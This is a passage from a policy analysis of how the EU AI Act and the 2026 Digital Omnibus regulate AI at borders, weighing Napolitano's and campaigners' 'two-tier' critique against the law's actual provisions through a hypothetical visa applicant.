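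The clearest examples of AI come from the EU's spending on its own borders. EuroMed Rights and Statewatch's *Europe's techno borders* (2023), published alongside Napolitano's report, counts 49 border technology projects that received more than €250 million from the EU between 2014 and 2022. The EU's security research programme has funded automated lie detectors and attempts to use large datasets to predict migration, the kinds of software the campaigners wanted the Act to ban.

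Napolitano can reply that her two-tier argument doesn't depend on every device containing AI. The Ombudsman's findings on missing assessments support that argument, but they point to a different remedy from the one the campaigners sought in the AI Act. If the EU had to assess the human rights risks of each project before funding it, as O'Reilly suggested for its trust funds, the requirement would cover all equipment, including patrol boats, whether or not it used AI.

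## The final law and her criticism of it, 2024 to 2026

Parliament approved the negotiated AI Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council followed on 21 May, according to European Sources Online. In the trilogues, Parliament's negotiators had given up two parts of its 2023 position that mattered to the campaigners. One was the ban on emotion recognition at borders, so Salma, the nurse from Tunis, could still face a lie detector in Marseille. The other was the high-risk label for migration forecasting.

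### What the final text does at borders

The AI Act as adopted bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and educational institutions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. It classifies the technology as high-risk elsewhere. Article 50 still requires a border force to tell travellers when it uses emotion recognition, but now exempts systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime.

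Article 5 also prohibits AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. Border authorities are not exempt from this ban, but it seldom helps travellers, because overstaying a visa, as Salma might be predicted to do, is not normally a crime. The ban's application is less clear in countries where irregular entry or stay is an offence.

The ban on live facial recognition by police in publicly accessible spaces has exceptions similar to those in the 2021 draft. Recital 19 excludes border control areas from the meaning of "publicly accessible", so the ban does not apply there.

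Annex III, the high-risk list, has four entries for migration, asylum and border control:

- lie detectors and similar tools;
- individual risk assessments;
- tools that help officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications;
- systems that detect, recognise or identify people.

The last entry is new since 2021. It covers drones and thermal cameras that use AI to spot people, as the campaigners had asked in December 2022. The list omits migration forecasting, and lawmakers removed tools that check travel documents, which the Commission had originally listed. Recital 60 addresses the campaigners' worry about forecasts in general terms. Under it, states should never use AI to get around the Refugee Convention or infringe the ban on refoulement. But a recital only helps courts interpret the law, and a person intercepted at sea could not enforce one on its own.

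Three further provisions ease the duties on authorities that use high-risk systems at borders:

- **Registration (Article 49).** Entries for migration systems go into a non-public section of the EU database, which only the Commission and certain supervisors can see. The entries also leave out the summary of the fundamental rights assessment. Salma's lawyer cannot look up whether the consulate uses scoring software.
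- **Human verification (Article 14).** Normally two competent people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. Migration and police authorities can skip this double check where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The general duty of human oversight remains.
- **Time (Article 111).** AI components of the EU's large migration and security databases have until the end of 2030 to comply, if they go into service before 2 August 2027.

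The lack of an export ban follows from the Act's scope, which covers companies that supply AI in the EU, users based there, and systems abroad whose results are used in the EU. A French company may therefore sell Tunisia a system that Article 5 prohibits in France, as long as the results are not used in the EU. Even when they are, Article 2(4) exempts foreign authorities that use AI under police or judicial cooperation agreements, if those authorities adequately safeguard people's rights.

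### What she said in 2024

Napolitano gave her criticism in Lea's interview shortly before the European elections of June 2024. She shared it with Fabio Chiusi, who led a project on automation and migration at the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. She based her two-tier argument on border and national-security exceptions for both "unacceptable" and high-risk systems, and described people on the move as "second-tier by default". She added that excluding military and national-security systems leaves a significant portion of applications "unregulated by the AI Act".

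Lea then asked how migrants could protect themselves from surveillance. Napolitano objected that the question put the burden on migrants and said, "These systems shouldn't exist in the first place." She also rejected the claim that the technology saves lives. She said Frontex has costly equipment for spotting boats in distress, yet failed to help in the shipwrecks off Pylos in Greece and Cutro in Italy. She cited a finding by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports that Frontex and the Libyan coast guard had exchanged more than 2,000 emails in three years.

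This last argument is about how agencies use information. A drone that finds a boat can help a rescue ship reach it or help Libyan forces take the passengers back. The AI Act has no rule about whom Frontex should call, and stricter requirements for the drone's software would make little difference to that choice.

The interview followed a joint talk at re:publica. In *Against Automated Fortress Europe*, their summary of the talk, Chiusi and Napolitano (2024) argued that adding AI to border surveillance would entrench "and even automate" discrimination against people on the move.

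Two months earlier, the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition had reached a similar verdict in *A dangerous precedent* (2024). It described "a parallel legal framework" for police, migration and national-security authorities, and blamed pressure from member states, police and the security industry. In EDRi's *#ProtectNotSurveil* (2024), Chris Jones, director of Statewatch, said that European governments and agencies had violated the rights of migrants and refugees for decades, and that the Act would lead to new ways of limiting arrivals.

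The coalition correctly said that forecasting was no longer on the high-risk list, but it was wrong to say that the list also omits biometric identification, which appears twice in Annex III. Its statement that the prohibitions "do not extend to the migration context" is also too broad, because border authorities, like everyone else, may not build face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet, or use biometric data to infer someone's race or religion.

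### How far the law has two tiers

Napolitano contrasts EU citizens with people coming to Europe, while the coalition contrasts security authorities with everyone else. One way to test her distinction is to compare what the police may do inside the EU with what migration authorities may do.

| Use or rule | Police inside the EU | Migration and border authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition, lie detectors | High-risk | High-risk |
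| Predicting what a person will do | Crime prediction prohibited if based solely on profiling, otherwise high-risk | Individual risk assessment high-risk |
| Live facial recognition | Prohibited in publicly accessible spaces, with exceptions | High-risk at border checks |
| Forecasts about places or groups | Not listed | Not listed |
| Registration | Non-public | Non-public |
| Two-person check of a biometric match | Can be waived by law | Can be waived by law |
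| Deadline for existing systems | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030, or end of 2030 in the large databases |

Most rows are the same, so the coalition's description fits the text better. Police in Marseille may use a lie detector on a French suspect, and a Tunisian who works in a French office has the same protection from emotion recognition as her colleagues. The 2030 date gives the migration databases only about five extra months, because public authorities have until August 2030 to make their other existing high-risk systems comply.

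The row on prediction supports Napolitano. The police need facts linking a person to a crime before they can use software to help assess that person's involvement, whereas a consulate can score Salma based on what other travellers did. Governments can reply that refusing a visa is not a punishment and that states have wide discretion over whom they admit. That reply is reasonable when the applicant wants a summer holiday, but much weaker when the person is seeking asylum, because states may not simply turn asylum seekers away.

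The law's practical effect also supports her claim more strongly than its text does. Even where the wording is neutral, foreigners are subject to these systems far more often than citizens are, because only foreigners apply for asylum or visas.

Another difference, which she did not mention in the interview, is that Article 2 covers "affected persons" only if they are "located in the Union". The Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system plays a main part in a decision that seriously affects them. Salma applies from Tunis, so a consulate could argue that she has no such right until she reaches the EU, which a refusal would prevent. The limit depends on location rather than nationality, but EU citizens do not have to apply from abroad for permission to come home.

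However, she goes too far in treating permission to use high-risk systems as a loophole in itself. Authorities may also use high-risk AI on citizens, for example to decide who gets welfare benefits. The duties for high-risk systems apply at the border as elsewhere, and the authority must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using a system. These duties do regulate the systems, though they may be too weak, especially when the public cannot see the register.

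### National security and the governments' case

The governments' main argument for the national-security exclusion is that the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 of the Act relies on this, and adds that security work has its own operational needs and national rules. There is also a practical case for secrecy, because smugglers could use a public register of the detection systems at each crossing to choose their routes.

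The coalition answered that member states could exempt any activity they considered relevant to national security, which "in theory" could include any matter of migration or policing. It also objected that secrecy would prevent affected people and journalists from finding out where authorities use AI.

The wording gives governments less freedom than the coalition feared. Article 2(3) excludes systems only where authorities use them "exclusively" for military, defence or national-security purposes. Under recital 24, a system that also serves ordinary policing or public security falls within the Act. Lawmakers would have had no reason to list border systems in Annex III if all border control counted as national security, so the Act covers Salma's visa score.

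Nobody can say how large Napolitano's "significant portion" is, because an intelligence service could screen arrivals with a separate tool and classify the work as national security. It would not have to register the tool even in the non-public section, so a supervisor might never learn of it. The national security exclusion doesn't by itself create two tiers, though, because the service could use the same tool on citizens.

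The argument about smugglers justifies less secrecy than the Act allows. A register could name the authority and the type of system without giving locations or technical details. This would be enough for Salma's lawyer to know what to ask.

### The Hermes Center paper and her work on detention

In May 2024 the Italian digital rights group Hermes Center and the Italian transparency group The Good Lobby published *I rischi dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Di Salvo, 2024), a paper on how Italy should apply the Act. Di Salvo wrote the analysis, and the paper credits Napolitano with supervision and coordination. The two organisations take responsibility for the recommendations, so these are not necessarily her own views.

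The first recommendation, under the heading of public spaces, is to ban facial recognition without exceptions. It draws on Italian experience. In 2020 the city of Como tested facial recognition in a park without a legal basis. The national police have had a face-matching system called SARI since 2017. Officials proposed its live version as a tool against immigration, but the data protection authority blocked it in 2021. If the government used facial recognition in public spaces anyway, the organisations wanted it to publish error rates and the crimes for which authorities had approved its use.

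On migration they asked only that journalists, NGOs and human rights observers have access to information about how the authorities manage databases such as AFIS, which holds fingerprints, and about how SARI's algorithms work. This is far from Napolitano's statement that the systems should not exist, and less than the coalition wanted. Di Salvo still relies heavily on the coalition's criticism and repeats one of its members' mistakes, that the Act bans biometric categorisation only in workplaces and schools.

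The difference may be because the paper addressed the Italian government, and Article 5 expressly allows member states to pass stricter laws on remote biometric identification. A national ban on facial recognition was therefore a realistic request. But Italy could also decide not to buy lie detectors or risk-scoring software for its border police, and the organisations did not ask for that.

Napolitano's 2025 contribution to the International Detention Coalition's study turned from the border to the treatment of migrants after they arrive. Alternatives to detention let migrants live in the community while the authorities decide their cases, sometimes with electronic tags or phone apps that track them. Software that scores how likely someone is to abscond would probably count as a high-risk individual risk assessment under the Act, because Annex III includes people who have already entered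 the EU. A tag that only transmits a location needs no AI, so the Act does not cover it, although the wearer might find the tracking more intrusive than a risk score.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* notes that the prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to follow in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The Commission proposed a package of changes in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council signed the final version on 8 July 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that compliance was more burdensome than expected because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervision.

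The high-risk duties for border systems now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. The delay is longer for many systems, because public authorities have until August 2030 to bring existing ones into line, and more systems will now count as existing. The European Union clarified that a whole model counts as existing if one unit was sold before the December 2027 date and the design stays the same. A border force could buy more copies of a 2027 scoring tool in 2028 and still not have to bring them into line until August 2030.

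So in December 2026 a consulate can score Salma's visa application without having to meet any of the Act's high-risk duties. Data protection and visa law still apply. Since August 2026, border guards who use emotion recognition on her have had to tell her, subject to the exception for crime.

The Omnibus left the border entries in Annex III, the national-security exclusion and the non-public register unchanged. One change it made bears on Napolitano's complaint that these systems are biased. Authorities that use high-risk AI may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Without such data, it can be hard to show that a visa tool treats one group worse than another. But the new rule does not require authorities to test for bias, and it gives border agencies another reason to hold sensitive information about foreigners.

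Napolitano had expected the Commission's AI Office to play a key role in applying the law. Its role at borders will probably be small. The Omnibus gives the Office sole charge of certain systems built on general-purpose models, but excludes those that border authorities provide. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the systems that EU agencies such as Frontex use.

Lawmakers also added two prohibitions that took effect on 2 December 2026 and do not concern migration. They cover AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent and AI that produces child sexual abuse material.

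Recent scholarship is as critical as the campaigners were. *The EU AI Act and the violent logics of border AI* (Fathallah, 2026) argues that AI at borders depends on taking data from migrants, predicting their movements and experimenting on them, and that the Act fails to restrain any of the three. The point about experiments adds the most to the campaigners' criticism. Anyone who tests high-risk AI in real conditions must register the test, but border authorities can do so in the non-public section of the register. People may therefore find it hard to learn that they were part of a trial, let alone seek redress.

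Elsewhere the essay overstates the gaps in the Act. The Act classifies remote biometric identification in border zones as high-risk, but Fathallah writes that excluding these zones from "publicly accessible spaces" permits "unregulated" capture of migrants' data. Annex III also lists individual risk assessment as high-risk, but Fathallah groups it with forecasting as something the Act "de-risks".

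The essay's proposals, which stop short of a ban, include a higher risk class for predictive analytics, an end to the transparency exemptions, and a right for migrants to opt out of data collection where appropriate. The higher risk class would be the easiest to adopt. The Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk and prohibited uses. It can add migration forecasting to the high-risk list on its own unless Parliament or the Council objects, whereas a ban would need new legislation.
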